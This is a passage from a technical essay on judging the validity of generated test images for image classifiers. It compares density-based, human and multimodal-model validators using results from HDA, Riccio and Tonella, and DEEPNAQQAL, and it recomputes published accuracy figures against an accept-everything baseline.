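A genetic algorithm then searches near each seed. It starts with 1,000 copies of the seed with random noise added and scores them as Maryam's search does, but with the sign reversed, so a positive value means a failure. Once most of the copies fail, the algorithm adds a reward for visual quality, such as a small mean squared difference from the seed. If the reward causes most copies to stop failing, the algorithm drops it until most fail again. No pixel may change by more than r, which is 0.1 for MNIST and 0.03 for SVHN on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

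Huang and colleagues set r using earlier work, which found that images with different labels in a dataset are always at least 2r apart. They treat this as a guarantee that changes within r preserve the label. The finding covers only the images in the dataset, so an unseen digit with a different label could lie closer. However, a limit of 0.1 is much tighter than the 0.3 at which Tramèr's group changed what people saw.

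On MNIST, HDA found nearby failures for 68% of the seeds it chose and 21% of randomly chosen seeds. Its chosen seeds also had nearly nine times the estimated density of the random ones. Huang and colleagues then compared HDA with Dola and colleagues' validator-guided search and with random sampling of an autoencoder's latent vectors, both of which also take the distribution into account.

| Search (MNIST) | Failures that passed the reconstruction check | Average distance from the seed |
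|---|---|---|
| HDA | 99.3% | 0.076 |
| Latent sampling | 98.5% | 0.558 |
| Dola and colleagues | 22.5% | 0.917 |

The paper uses "valid" for the images that passed. Latent sampling did almost as well as HDA by that standard, but its images were more than five times as far from their seeds as r allows. One image that began as a 7 looks like a 1, and others are hard to read.

The researchers also retrained networks on the failures that each method had found. They then measured accuracy on ordinary test images and on a fresh set of altered ones, all of which the original network had got wrong. These are the SVHN results after retraining with 50,000 generated images:

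| Source of the retraining images | Accuracy on altered images | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 0% | 94.9% |
| HDA | 91.3% | 80.6% |
| PGD, a standard attack that follows the network's gradients | 70.1% | 63.8% |
| Coverage-guided testing | 56.6% | 76.4% |
| Latent sampling | 24.0% | 78.2% |
| Dola and colleagues | 18.2% | 72.2% |

Of the retrained networks, the one retrained with HDA has the best figure in both columns. But the altered images came from a search with the same preference for visual quality, which gives HDA's own images an advantage. The results on ordinary test images may matter more, because if the training data represent future inputs, as Huang and colleagues assume, these images are the best available sample of the inputs in use. The original network misclassified about one in 20 of them, and the network retrained with HDA misclassified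 about one in five. With only 500 generated images, accuracy on ordinary images fell much less, to 93.9%, and accuracy on altered images was 51.2%.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge the assumption in their conclusion and plan to relax it. Until they do, p_g describes the training data. If those data contain no fog, the method is unlikely to choose a foggy seed, however often fog occurs in use. The features can also miss important differences between images. When the researchers clustered the encoded MNIST images and compared the clusters with the true digits, the match was 0.565 on a scale from 0 to 1. For SVHN it was 0.015, so the features there carry almost no information about which digit an image shows. A house number that is "common" under this model may just have common colours or lighting.

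### What can reach the network

HDA limits pixel changes so that they stay faint, but a camera might never produce them. Before an image reaches the network, light passes through a lens, a sensor converts it into numbers, and software cleans and often compresses the result. A change can enter at any of these steps, and a later step may remove it. In the stop-sign system that Hawkins describes, software may even out the light, reduce sensor noise and resize the picture. It might also reject images that are too dark or noisy, or that show signs of a damaged camera. A generator that edits the final array of pixels bypasses the lens, the sensor and this software.

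Rounding alone can undo very small changes. An image with 256 brightness levels has steps of about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, so if a generator changes a pixel by 0.001, the pixel returns to its old value when the software stores the image. JPEG compression also discards fine detail within blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and may erase faint noise of the kind that DLFuzz adds. Compression leaves visible traces too, and images with those traces are relevant tests for a system that receives compressed images. The simplest check is to pass each generated image through the real processing steps and see whether the network still fails.

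Dirt is relevant for almost any outdoor camera, but its appearance depends on the optics. A speck on the front of a lens is far out of focus, so it usually appears as a soft, dim blot that stays in the same place from frame to frame. The same speck on the glass of a document scanner is close to the plane of focus and can leave a sharp mark. DeepXplore's small black patches may therefore be more relevant to a system that reads scanned postcodes than to one that drives a car.

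Sensor noise makes it hard to say what "could arise" means. If the noise follows a Gaussian distribution, every array of pixels has some chance of occurring, including a picture of static, so a strict reading would make every input relevant. A tester has to set a probability below which an input no longer counts, and some of the failures in Huang's experiments would be far below any sensible threshold. The researchers estimated how often a random change within the limit r would make the network err. For the selected MNIST seeds, the logarithm of that probability averaged about −22, which is roughly three in ten billion if the logarithm is natural and less if it is base 10. A search still found failures around most of those seeds. For the selected clothing images, the average was −1.24, or about 29% if the logarithm is natural, so ordinary noise of that size could well cause failures there.

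The amount of noise added to test images should be based on the camera that will be used. Sahu and Carlan added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to their railway pictures, and the network's score fell from about 58% to below 5%. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, this standard deviation is around 25 of 256 grey levels, which would be very heavy noise in daylight but might be plausible for a cheap sensor at night. They did not base the noise level on a particular camera, so the result shows that the network is fragile, but not that trains will encounter this much noise.

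An operational profile is little help against a deliberate attacker, who chooses inputs that cause failures, however rare they are in normal use. An image that random noise would produce three times in ten billion can appear on the first day if an attacker computes and submits it. Its relevance depends on what the attacker can access. An attacker who can alter the data between the camera and the network can submit any array, but one who can only put a sticker on a stop sign has to find a change that still causes a failure at different distances and angles, in different lighting, and after the camera's own processing.

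An attacker can use HDA without knowing the network's internals, because it requires only the network's outputs. However, it may evaluate 1,000 candidates in each of up to 500 rounds for a single seed. The operator of a live system could detect or block so many queries, but an attacker with a copy of the network could run them in private. Sahu and Carlan advise testers to confirm that an adversarial image could occur in the domain before they rely on it. For a postcode reader in a locked sorting office, this check may rule out adversarial images altogether. A bank that accepts photographs of cheques from its customers' phones has no control over the image file, so it should routinely test for adversarial images.

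## How the four notions relate

Suppose the tester has chosen a density threshold, a panel of readers, and a minimum probability for an input to count as relevant, so that each of the four notions is a property that a generated image either has or lacks. This gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and how many can occur depends on where the correct label comes from.

### Labels from readers and labels from facts

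For handwritten digits, the correct label is usually whatever a competent reader would say, so label preservation implies recognisability if the seed is clear. When an image generated from a clear 5 keeps its label, readers recognise it as a 5. The reverse doesn't hold, since a 5 that has become a clear 3 is recognisable but has a different label. The implication can also fail if the seed is ambiguous. A copy of an image halfway between 4 and 9 can keep the label "0.5 for 4, 0.5 for 9" although no reader could confidently choose either.

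In other tasks the label comes from a fact outside the image, such as a biopsy result. *Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies* covers 186 studies of neural networks for cancer diagnosis. Half of them used a definitive standard such as tissue analysis or follow-up, and 40% documented annotation by a specialist radiologist, so both kinds of label are common.

Le Lan and Dinh have a notation that helps here. They write ω for the underlying outcome, such as the object in front of the camera, and x = X(ω) for the image of it, and they attach the label to ω. A label that comes from a fact is then a function of the scene, Y(ω), and a generated image preserves it when

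Y(ω′) = Y(ω)

where ω′ is the scene behind the generated image. Nothing in this condition requires the image to reveal the label.

Suppose a simulator places a pedestrian 50 metres ahead of a car and then adds fog. In the standard model of fog, contrast shrinks by a factor of e^(−βd), where d is the distance and β is the density of the fog. With β = 0.15 per metre, a difference of 200 grey levels between coat and background shrinks to about 0.1 of a level, which almost always disappears when the camera rounds to whole levels. The label is still "pedestrian" because the pedestrian is still there, but the picture is practically the same as one of an empty road, so no network could label both correctly.

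People can also fail to find the answer in an image that contains it. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a network to predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye specialists can't readily do. The network was right on 86.5% of ordinary photographs and on 77.0% of 714 photographs that retina specialists had judged too poor to grade. Guessing would be right about half the time. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, obtained an AUROC of up to 0.75 on patients with diabetic eye disease, and *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* reports a similar ability for self-reported race. Every image in tasks like these has a correct label that a tester can look up,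 even though none has semantic validity.

A network's measured quality depends on which labels it is tested against. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of a deep-learning algorithm for referable thoracic abnormalities on chest radiographs*, compared a commercial network's reading of chest X-rays with CT scans, which show the chest in far more detail. The scans revealed abnormalities in 618 of 5,887 people. In 405 of those cases, at least one of three radiologists could see something on the X-ray. The network detected 69.6% of the 618 cases but 82.7% of the 405.

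These percentages imply that the network also flagged about 95 of the 213 cases (45%) in which no radiologist saw anything. It flagged 26% of the people who had no abnormality, so some of the 95 were probably flagged by chance. The higher rate among the 213 cases suggests that other X-rays contained signs that the radiologists had missed.

Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, counted a finding only if a CT scan confirmed it and radiologists also judged it visible on the X-ray. They argue that counting everything on the CT scan would inflate the number of apparent misses. But under their rule, correctly marking a real nodule that the radiologists judged invisible counts as a false positive.

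Labels based on facts also require the image to come from a scene, which many generators can't supply. If a program smooths a tumour out of an X-ray, the patient still has the tumour, but the image is no longer a recording of that patient. A simulator can supply the label because it produces the image from a known scene. An edit that imitates fog or a dirty lens can also keep the original label if it doesn't change the object. For most other edits, the tester has to rely on the judgement of people who look at the image.

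### The sixteen combinations

If readers determine the label, an unrecognisable image cannot keep its label, which rules out four of the 16 combinations and leaves 12. If facts determine the label, all 16 can occur. Each example in the table applies to the system it mentions, and the last four rows are possible only if facts determine the label.

| Likely | Recognisable | Label kept | Relevant | Example |
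|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | A neat 5 with a slightly longer top stroke, for a postcode reader |
| yes | yes | yes | no | A tram stop, slightly brightened, for a system trained on trams and trains but used only on main lines |
| yes | yes | no | yes | A house number that has turned from 5 to 1 |
| yes | yes | no | no | A tram signal turned from stop to go, for the same main-line system |
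| yes | no | no | yes | A 5 turned into a scrawl of a kind that also occurs in the training data |
| yes | no | no | no | A pizza turned into a patchwork of familiar textures |
| no | yes | yes | yes | A stop sign in snow, for an all-weather system trained without snow; a clean 5 on a grey background, for a reader of grey envelopes |
| no | yes | yes | no | A readable 5 with noise that no camera produces |
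| no | yes | no | yes | A 5 on a grey background turned into a 3, for the reader of grey envelopes |
| no | yes | no | no | A 5 turned into a 3, with noise that no camera produces |
| no | no | no | yes | A frame from a camera blinded by the sun, after the pedestrian in the seed has left the road |
| no | no | no | no | A 5 turned into static |
| yes | no | yes | yes | A blurred retinal photograph like many in the training data, with the patient's sex on record |
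| yes | no | yes | no | The same photograph, for a clinic whose camera rejects blurred shots |
| no | no | yes | yes | A frame from a blinded camera, with the pedestrian still on the road |
| no | no | yes | no | A pedestrian hidden by thick fog, for a vehicle that works only indoors |

The last four images are the same whichever kind of label the tester uses, but if readers determine the label, the entry under "label kept" changes to "no".

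For each notion, the table has an image that fails only that one. The snow image fails only on likelihood, the tram stop only on relevance, the altered house number only on its label, and the blurred retinal photograph only on recognisability. So passing three of the checks doesn't guarantee passing the fourth, except that an image must be recognisable if its label comes from readers.

Several of these images come from the experiment by Riccio and Tonella, who also explain how some of them arise. Generators that can alter every pixel often leave an MNIST digit on a background that isn't completely black. The automated validators rejected such digits, even when people could easily read them, because their autoencoders were trained only on digits with completely black backgrounds. ImageNet contains so many kinds of fine detail that an autoencoder trained on it can rebuild almost any picture,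 so a validator that uses one can accept the patchwork of textures even though it makes no sense as a whole.

Riccio and Tonella consider images with such artificial noise more relevant to security testing than to functional testing, so the noisy 5 would move to a "relevant" row if the tester were concerned about attackers.

### When one check can replace another

Testers rarely have the time or information to make all four checks, so they often use one in place of another, and each substitution depends on a condition.

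| Check made | Stands in for | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Label preservation | Recognisability | Readers determine the label, and the seed was clear |
| Recognisability | Label preservation | The change is too small to reach another class |
| Distributional validity | Recognisability | Nearly all training images are readable, and the score drops when an image becomes unreadable |
| Distributional validity | Operational relevance | The training data are a fair sample of use, and the tester can afford to lose rare conditions |
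| Operational relevance | Distributional validity | The training data include plenty of examples of every condition of use |
| Recognisability | Operational relevance | Users may submit anything that people can recognise, as in some phone apps |

The substitution in the first row takes the least effort. If readers name the class they see instead of answering yes or no, the tester can assess both recognisability and label preservation from one answer. The tester can then devote the remaining effort to checking whether the input could arise in use.

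The two substitutions that start from distributional validity are the most tempting, because a program can compute a density score without human judgment, but their conditions are the hardest to meet. One way to judge these substitutions is to assume an ideal density model.

### If the training data were perfect

If the training data were a perfect sample of the inputs in use and the density model were exact, each condition would be as common in the training data as in use. Accuracy on held-out images would then estimate accuracy in use without reweighting, and a density threshold that kept 95% of the training distribution would also keep 95% of future inputs.

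The remaining 5% would still be real inputs. If a system received a million images a day, the threshold would reject about 50,000 of them, all relevant because they arose in use. Knowing the exact density wouldn't determine which 5% to reject. Le Lan and Dinh point out that a distribution can be divided in infinitely many ways so that one part holds 95% of the probability. With a standard normal distribution, a tester could reject values beyond ±1.96, values above 1.645, or values within 0.063 of zero, and would reject 5% each time. A density threshold rejects the values beyond ±1.96, which is right only if anomalies lie in the tails.

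An accepted image might not be relevant either. An image can score better than any real one even though the camera will practically never record it, as with the grey smudge at the peak of a Gaussian.

Real data also contain images that people can't read, and an exact model would assign those images their true density. In the study by Korot and colleagues, 35.7% of one set of retinal photographs and 32.2% of another were too poor to grade. Even if a threshold rejected 5% of the first set and every rejected photograph was ungradable, about 32% of the accepted photographs would still be ungradable. The density check would therefore do little to ensure that a specialist could confirm the answers of a network that grades eye disease.

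Label preservation would remain open as well, because the density of an image doesn't depend on the seed. The tester would need a separate exact density p(x | c) for each class c, and could then apply Bayes' rule:

P(c | x) = p(x | c) P(c) / p(x)

This gives the probability of each label for the generated image. But anyone who could compute those probabilities would already have the best possible classifier and could use it in place of the network under test.

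Rare events would also be rare in an unbiased sample. If one image in 10,000 shows snow, a sample of 10,000 images has a 37% chance of containing no snow. A much larger sample would contain some, but only about one image in 10,000 would show it, no matter how much harm misreading a sign in snow could do. Density is also an unreliable guide to rarity. White frames from a blinded camera are nearly identical, so they occupy a tiny volume of pixel space and can have a high density even if they seldom occur.

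### A right answer or a right refusal

The white frame is a poor test of a pedestrian detector because it contains nothing to detect, but it is a good test of the car, which has to respond sensibly when its camera is blinded. A classifier has no error value to return, but a complete system can withhold the classifier's answer and ask a person, or take some other safe action. A tester therefore needs to know whether the correct behaviour is to label an input or to refuse it.

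Ghobari and colleagues rejected a white-out image of a power line as unreadable, and it makes sense to leave it out of the classifier's error count. But if the developers discard every white-out, they won't find out whether the product reports "no fault" for equipment that nobody can see. The image belongs in the product's test set, with "cannot inspect" as the expected output.

Some inputs call for a response between a plain label and a refusal. For the ultrasound scan with an unfamiliar implant, Weiss and colleagues suggest that the system ask a specialist, whose answer can also serve as new training data. Their ambiguous scan calls for a probability, since the picture lacks the information needed to choose a label and more training data wouldn't supply it.

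*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) records both kinds of correct behaviour for 4,006 street images taken in fog, rain, snow or darkness. Annotators first labelled each image by itself, leaving blank any pixel they weren't certain about. They then used video from the same drive and a picture of the same place in clear weather to fill in the blanks where they could and correct their mistakes. A separate mask marks every pixel whose label changed between the two stages. The clear-weather picture can show a kerb hidden under snow, but not a pedestrian who was there only on the snowy day, so the annotators had to rely on the video for moving objects.

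A network tested on these images gives a label and a confidence for each pixel. The scoring method averages results over a range of confidence thresholds. Confidence below the threshold counts in the network's favour if the mask marks the pixel as one the annotators couldn't read at first, and against it otherwise. A correct label with confidence above the threshold counts in its favour anywhere. The network can therefore score well on a hidden kerb either by labelling it correctly with high confidence or by giving it low confidence.

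DeepLabv3+, one of the networks Sakaridis and colleagues tested, scored 70.0% when they treated it as fully confident everywhere. Using its softmax values as the confidence lowered the score to 67.8%, so refusing on that basis was worse than never refusing. Using the mask itself as the confidence raised the score to 73.3%, and for the night images alone it raised the score from 59.2% to 67.1%. The labels were the same in all three cases and only the decision about when to trust them differed, so a test of labels alone would have missed the difference.

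The cost of a refusal also affects when it is correct. Suppose that a postcode reader can pass a letter to a clerk for 10 cents, and that sending a letter to the wrong town costs €2. Refusing is cheaper whenever the chance of an error exceeds 0.10 / 2 = 5%. If the clerk cost 50 cents, the limit would be 25%, and the reader should label many of the same letters that it would have refused at 10 cents.

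A moving car can't refer a difficult input to a clerk, so its fallback has to be an action. In the fog described earlier, visibility is about 20 metres, by one common definition: the distance at which objects keep about 5% of their contrast. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared after a half-second delay can stop within that distance from about 42 km/h. A tester can therefore place a pedestrian 50 metres ahead, hidden by the fog, and check the car's speed, even though no detector could label the pedestrian correctly.

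This works because fog is visible, so the car can detect it and slow down. Some missing information leaves no trace in the input. Basar and colleagues treated lung nodules smaller than 6 mm as invisible on an X-ray, and an X-ray of a patient with such a nodule can look exactly like that of a healthy person. The system then can't distinguish the two, and to refuse both it would have to refuse nearly every normal X-ray. A hospital that needs to find these nodules has to send its highest-risk patients for a CT scan.

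## What happened when density models and people judged the same images

Examples show that an input can be valid under one of the four notions and invalid under another, but measuring how often this happens takes an experiment in which density models and people judge the same images. Riccio and Tonella ran one with 1,080 generated images, each of which a classifier had given a label other than the expected one. Two automated validators scored the images, and 220 crowd workers said what they saw in them. The results cover every notion except operational relevance.

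The images came from DeepXplore, DLFuzz, SINVAD, Feature Perturbations and DeepJanus. Each tool made 100 images for MNIST, 100 for SVHN and 20 for ImageNet, except DeepJanus, which made none for ImageNet because Riccio and Tonella found no good way to describe complex photographs as editable curves. The expected label was 5 for every digit image and pizza for every ImageNet image. The researchers set no limit on search time because they were comparing validity, not speed. They also had to adapt some tools. For example, they changed DeepXplore to look for errors by one network instead of disagreements among several, and gave SINVAD a GAN for ImageNet.

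The validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, both score an image by how well an autoencoder reconstructs it. Two workers judged each image, and the researchers discarded images on which the workers disagreed.

| Images | DAIV accepted | SelfOracle accepted | People accepted | Label kept | Sound failures per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, DeepXplore | 35% | 35% | 81% | 92% | 69 |
| MNIST, DLFuzz | 37% | 85% | 100% | 99% | 98 |
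| MNIST, SINVAD | 97% | 100% | 100% | 58% | 56 |
| MNIST, Feature Perturbations | 90% | 100% | 99% | 54% | 50 |
| MNIST, DeepJanus | 97% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 89 |
| SVHN, DeepXplore | 51% | 99% | 77% | 79% | 41 |
| SVHN, DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 96% | 50% | 35 |
| SVHN, SINVAD | 100% | 100% | 90% | 9% | 6 |
| SVHN, Feature Perturbations | 99% | 100% | 81% | 46% | 28 |
| SVHN, DeepJanus | 0% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 4 |
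| ImageNet, DeepXplore | 100% | 100% | 90% | 94% | 85 |
| ImageNet, DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 95 |
| ImageNet, SINVAD | 100% | 100% | 60% | 83% | 25 |
| ImageNet, Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100 |

The human acceptance rates cover only images both workers agreed on, and "label kept" is a share of the images people accepted. The last column is calculated from the paper's numbers but doesn't appear in the paper.

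### Opposite verdicts

On MNIST, DAIV and people disagreed most about DLFuzz's digits. People accepted every digit whose validity they agreed on, but DAIV accepted only 37%, because the noise DLFuzz adds leaves the background not quite black.

On SVHN, SelfOracle accepted 99% of DeepXplore's images and DAIV accepted 51%, although the two validators' autoencoders are nearly the same. Riccio and Tonella trace the gap mainly to how the validators were trained and set up. DAIV's threshold comes from a comparison with CIFAR-10, and about half of DeepXplore's altered house numbers scored more like CIFAR-10 photographs than like house numbers. The validators agreed with each other about DeepJanus's house numbers but were mostly wrong. DeepJanus redraws a house number as a black-and-white outline, which looks nothing like a colour photograph. The validators together accepted one image in 100, although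 people could read 61% of the images.

On ImageNet, the validators accepted every image, including SINVAD's, of which people accepted 60%. The researchers had chosen celebrity portraits as DAIV's foreign dataset, but the autoencoder could also rebuild many of these. The scores for the portraits and the ImageNet images therefore overlapped heavily, and no threshold separated them well.

Feature Perturbations generates its ImageNet images with the same GAN as SINVAD, yet people accepted all 20 of its images. Riccio and Tonella think the difference arises because its search keeps the values inside the GAN within the range observed during training, while SINVAD's doesn't. The samples are small, however. SINVAD's 60% is six images out of ten, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 88%.

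### From 100 failures to six

SINVAD's house numbers look good by the first three measures in the table. Both validators accepted all of them, and people accepted 90%. But only 9% of the accepted ones were still 5s. The number of sound failures per 100 generated images is

100 × a × v × ℓ

where a is the share of images on which the workers agreed, v is the share of those that they accepted, and ℓ is the share of accepted images that kept the label. For SINVAD on SVHN this gives 100 × 0.74 × 0.90 × 0.09, or about six. A tester who relied on either validator would have kept all 100.

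Six is a conservative count because it excludes the 26 disputed images as unsound. If all 26 had been readable 5s, the total would be 32. The classifier may also have misclassified some of the other 61 accepted images, which showed digits other than 5, but the published figures don't show how many.

Across all five tools, 362 of the 500 MNIST images and 114 of the 500 SVHN images were sound failures. For ImageNet, the figure was 61 of 80. The ranking of the tools also changed with the dataset. DeepJanus came second on MNIST with 89 sound failures and last on SVHN with four, because its curves represent pen strokes much better than photographed house numbers.

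DLFuzz's alterations alone don't easily explain its result on SVHN. Its noise is meant to be invisible, and 99% of its readable MNIST images kept their label, so it seems unlikely to have turned half of the readable house numbers into other digits. Some of the original photographs may have been hard to read, or may have shown a neighbouring digit that the workers named instead. Riccio and Tonella don't report how people labelled the unaltered photographs, so we can't tell how much of the low label preservation on SVHN comes from the generators and how much from the difficulty of the photographs.

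### The 78% agreement

Riccio and Tonella report that the validators had an average accuracy of 78%, where accuracy is the share of images on which a validator gave the same verdict as the two workers. They averaged accuracy over the generators for each dataset, then over the three datasets and the two validators. They call 78% a good match, but warn that the validators struggle with varied datasets such as ImageNet.

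The paper also gives the number of images behind each percentage, and adding these up leads to a different result. The totals below and the comparison in the last column are not in the paper.

| Dataset and validator | Readable images accepted | Unreadable images rejected | Accuracy | Accuracy of accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, DAIV | 321 of 459 | 0 of 19 | 67% | 96% |
| MNIST, SelfOracle | 399 of 459 | 0 of 19 | 83% | 96% |
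| SVHN, DAIV | 218 of 296 | 40 of 70 | 70% | 81% |
| SVHN, SelfOracle | 249 of 296 | 29 of 70 | 76% | 81% |
| ImageNet, either | 64 of 64 | 0 of 6 | 91% | 91% |

A program that accepted every image would have matched people's judgments at least as often as either validator on all three datasets. Its agreement rate, averaged in the same way as the 78%, would be 88%.

The published counts and percentages conflict slightly for DLFuzz on MNIST. According to the percentages, SelfOracle accepted 85% of DLFuzz's images and DAIV accepted 37 of 100. According to the counts, SelfOracle accepted all 99 of the agreed images and DAIV accepted 40 of them. Maryam and colleagues later ran both validators on the same images for *DEEPNAQQAL*, and their results matched the counts, so the counts are probably right. Using the percentages instead would lower SelfOracle's accuracy on MNIST and put it further below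 the accuracy of accepting every image.

Accuracy can hide a useless filter when most images are valid. If v is the share of valid images, s the share of valid images that a validator accepts, and r the share of invalid images that it rejects, then

accuracy = v·s + (1 − v)·r

A validator that accepts every image has s = 1 and r = 0, so its accuracy is v. Another validator can beat that only if more than half of the images it rejects are invalid. On MNIST, DAIV rejected 138 of the agreed images and SelfOracle rejected 60, and people could read all of them. On SVHN, people couldn't read 40 of the 118 images DAIV rejected, or 29 of the 76 SelfOracle rejected.

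The formula also explains much of SelfOracle's advantage over DAIV. SelfOracle's false-alarm rate was set to 0.01%, so it came closer than DAIV to accepting every image. On SVHN, SelfOracle was more accurate than DAIV even though it caught fewer unreadable images.

One remedy is to average s and r, a measure called balanced accuracy, which always gives 50% to a validator that accepts everything. DAIV scores 35% on MNIST and 65% on SVHN, SelfOracle scores 43% and 63%, and both score 50% on ImageNet. By this measure, both validators separated readable from unreadable SVHN images somewhat better than chance. DAIV raised the share of readable SVHN images from 81% to 88% but rejected 26% of the readable ones. A tester might still want such a filter if unreadable images do far more harm than lost tests.

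Nearly all of that information was about which tool had made the image. DAIV rejected every DeepJanus house number and SelfOracle rejected all but one, and DeepJanus happened to have the lowest share of readable images. DeepJanus made 30 of the 40 unreadable house numbers that DAIV caught and all 29 that SelfOracle caught. The tester could have had the same benefit by dropping DeepJanus. Among DeepXplore's house numbers, 78% of the images DAIV accepted were readable, as were 76% of those it rejected.

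On MNIST, filtering DeepXplore's output with DAIV would have reduced the share of readable digits from 81% to 36%, because DAIV accepted all 18 unreadable digits and only ten of the 75 readable ones. DeepXplore's lighting change had turned some of the digits into almost completely white or black squares. If most of the 18 were black, that would explain the result, because an autoencoder trained on digits with black backgrounds can rebuild a black square almost perfectly.

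The validators rejected none of the 19 unreadable digits, but this sample is too small to show that they never would. Even if the 19 were independent, the result would be compatible with a true rejection rate as high as 18%, and they may not be independent, because 18 of them came from the same tool. The evidence against the validators on MNIST comes mainly from the much larger number of readable digits they rejected.

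Riccio and Tonella also tested whether validators and people differed significantly, but the test compared only how many images each accepted. If people rejected 18 of 93 images and a validator rejected 18 different ones, the totals would match even though the two disagreed on 36 images. The accuracy figure is better because it compares verdicts image by image, provided it appears beside the score a validator would get by accepting every image.

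### A validator trained on human verdicts

Riccio and Tonella suggested that future validators should learn from human judgements. Maryam and colleagues did this with DEEPNAQQAL. They took VGG16, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet, kept its internal layers fixed and trained a new final part to predict whether people would accept an image. For MNIST and SVHN, they used the earlier study's images and verdicts. For ImageNet, they generated 480 new images and asked 96 people to judge them. In the main comparison, they trained the program on 70% of the images, tested it on the other 30%, and repeated this seven times.

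Unreadable images were scarce, so the researchers made extra copies of them with slight crops, rotations and colour changes. They kept a copy only if the classifier under test still misclassified it. The program therefore trained only on images that the classifier had got wrong, which is the kind of image the program would have to judge.

They compared it with DAIV and SelfOracle, with three multimodal models, which take pictures as well as text, and with DeepSVDD. DeepSVDD trains a network φ to map the training images close to a central point c, and accepts a new image x if

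‖φ(x) − c‖ ≤ R

where R is a radius that may leave up to 10% of the training images outside. It needs neither a density nor a reconstruction, but a single sphere is a poor fit for data that form several clusters. These are the accuracies:

| Validator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEEPNAQQAL | 98.0% | 85.9% | 96.1% |
| DAIV | 67.7% | 70.1% | 94.7% |
| SelfOracle | 83.4% | 75.9% | 93.9% |
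| DeepSVDD | 82.6% | 79.2% | 68.4% |
| LLaVA | 66.7% | 61.0% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o | 77.7% | 68.2% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.2% | 75.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepting everything | about 96% | about 81% | about 95% |

The last row is again an addition. Its MNIST and SVHN values follow from the earlier counts, because the researchers kept the share of valid images the same when they split the data. They don't publish that share for the new ImageNet images. If DAIV accepted all of them, as it did in the earlier study, any model that accepts every image would also score 94.7%.

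DEEPNAQQAL is the only validator that beats accepting everything on the two digit datasets. Its lead over that baseline is about two points on MNIST, five on SVHN and perhaps one on ImageNet, much less than its 14-point lead over the best rival on MNIST. The two-point lead is still meaningful because a test set held about 143 MNIST digits, of which only five or six were unreadable. DEEPNAQQAL made about three errors, so it must have caught around half of the unreadable digits or more, while DAIV and SelfOracle caught none.

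DeepSVDD's 68.4% accuracy on ImageNet is doubtful, because the same paper reports at least 74% for each of the four generators and an average of 89%. The low figure is more likely due to an error or a different configuration than to the method itself.

Both papers give the same false-alarm rate for SelfOracle, written as 0.01% in the earlier study and 10⁻⁴ in the later one, although Maryam and colleagues also write that they set theirs 100 times lower. SelfOracle's results are almost identical in the two papers, at 83.4% and 83.5% on MNIST and 75.9% and 76.0% on SVHN. The claimed factor of 100 probably comes from someone reading 0.01% as 0.01.

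### Generators it had not seen

A tester with a new generator has no human verdicts on its images. To simulate this, Maryam and colleagues trained DEEPNAQQAL on all generators but one and tested it on the one left out. Accuracy fell to an average of 96.0% on MNIST, 81.9% on SVHN and 92.9% on ImageNet. Accepting every image would have averaged 95.9% on MNIST, 80.9% on SVHN and, assuming DAIV again accepted all the images, 93.9% on ImageNet. Most of DEEPNAQQAL's advantage therefore depended on training on images from the same generator.

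The SVHN results show that the program did more than copy the majority verdict:

| Generator left out (SVHN) | DEEPNAQQAL | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 86.8% | 76.5% |
| DLFuzz | 84.9% | 95.9% |
| SINVAD | 82.6% | 90.5% |
| Feature Perturbations | 81.7% | 81.3% |
| DeepJanus | 73.7% | 60.5% |

The program did better than accepting every image on the two tools with the most unreadable images. It did worse on the two with the fewest, where it rejected too many good ones, so on average it nearly matched accepting everything. It could still be useful to a tester whose new generator often ruins images, even if it has never seen that generator's images before. DeepSVDD's figures for DLFuzz, SINVAD, Feature Perturbations and DeepJanus are the same as those for accepting everything, so it probably accepted every image from those four tools.

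MNIST is a harder test than the averages suggest. Of the 19 unreadable digits, 18 came from DeepXplore and one from Feature Perturbations. When the researchers left DeepXplore out of the training data, the program trained on only one unreadable digit and slightly altered copies of it. It then classified 84.3% of DeepXplore's digits correctly, compared with 80.6% for accepting every digit. When its training included other DeepXplore digits, its accuracy reached 98%.

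The same caution applies to the finding that DEEPNAQQAL needs little data. With a tenth of the training images, its accuracy on MNIST fell 1.4 points to 96.7%, which is less than a point above a program that needs no data. A simpler version of the network lost 3.2 points and scored below that program.

### Asking a multimodal model

The multimodal models had the advantage of needing no labelled images. Maryam and colleagues gave each model a single image and a written definition of validity for the dataset, then asked whether the image was valid. Adding examples to the prompt made the models' judgements worse, because they repeated the examples' labels regardless of what the new image showed.

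All three models scored lower on the digits than they would have by accepting every image, and probably on ImageNet too. GPT-5.1 did especially badly on DLFuzz's 99 MNIST images, accepting only 26% of them when people had accepted them all. It accepted 94% of DeepJanus's clean digits. The researchers suspect that the models saw few images like DLFuzz's in training. The models may also have taken "valid" to mean "clean" and rejected readable digits for their noise, which would be a judgement of realism. On SINVAD's ImageNet pictures, where a grasp of meaning should help most, GPT-4o matched people 48% of the time and GPT-5.1 70%, while accepting everything would have scored about 77%. GPT-5.1 dates from 2025, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

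A later experiment got much better results from a multimodal judge by giving it more information. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures or decide whether a statement fits them. Its generator alters the picture, the text or both. When the tested model's answer changes, the judge, Llama-4-Maverick, receives the original input, its correct answer and the altered input. It decides whether the altered input is meaningful and whether the correct answer to the original still holds. It receives the tested model's answer only in a second, separate call, in which it decides whether that answer is wrong.

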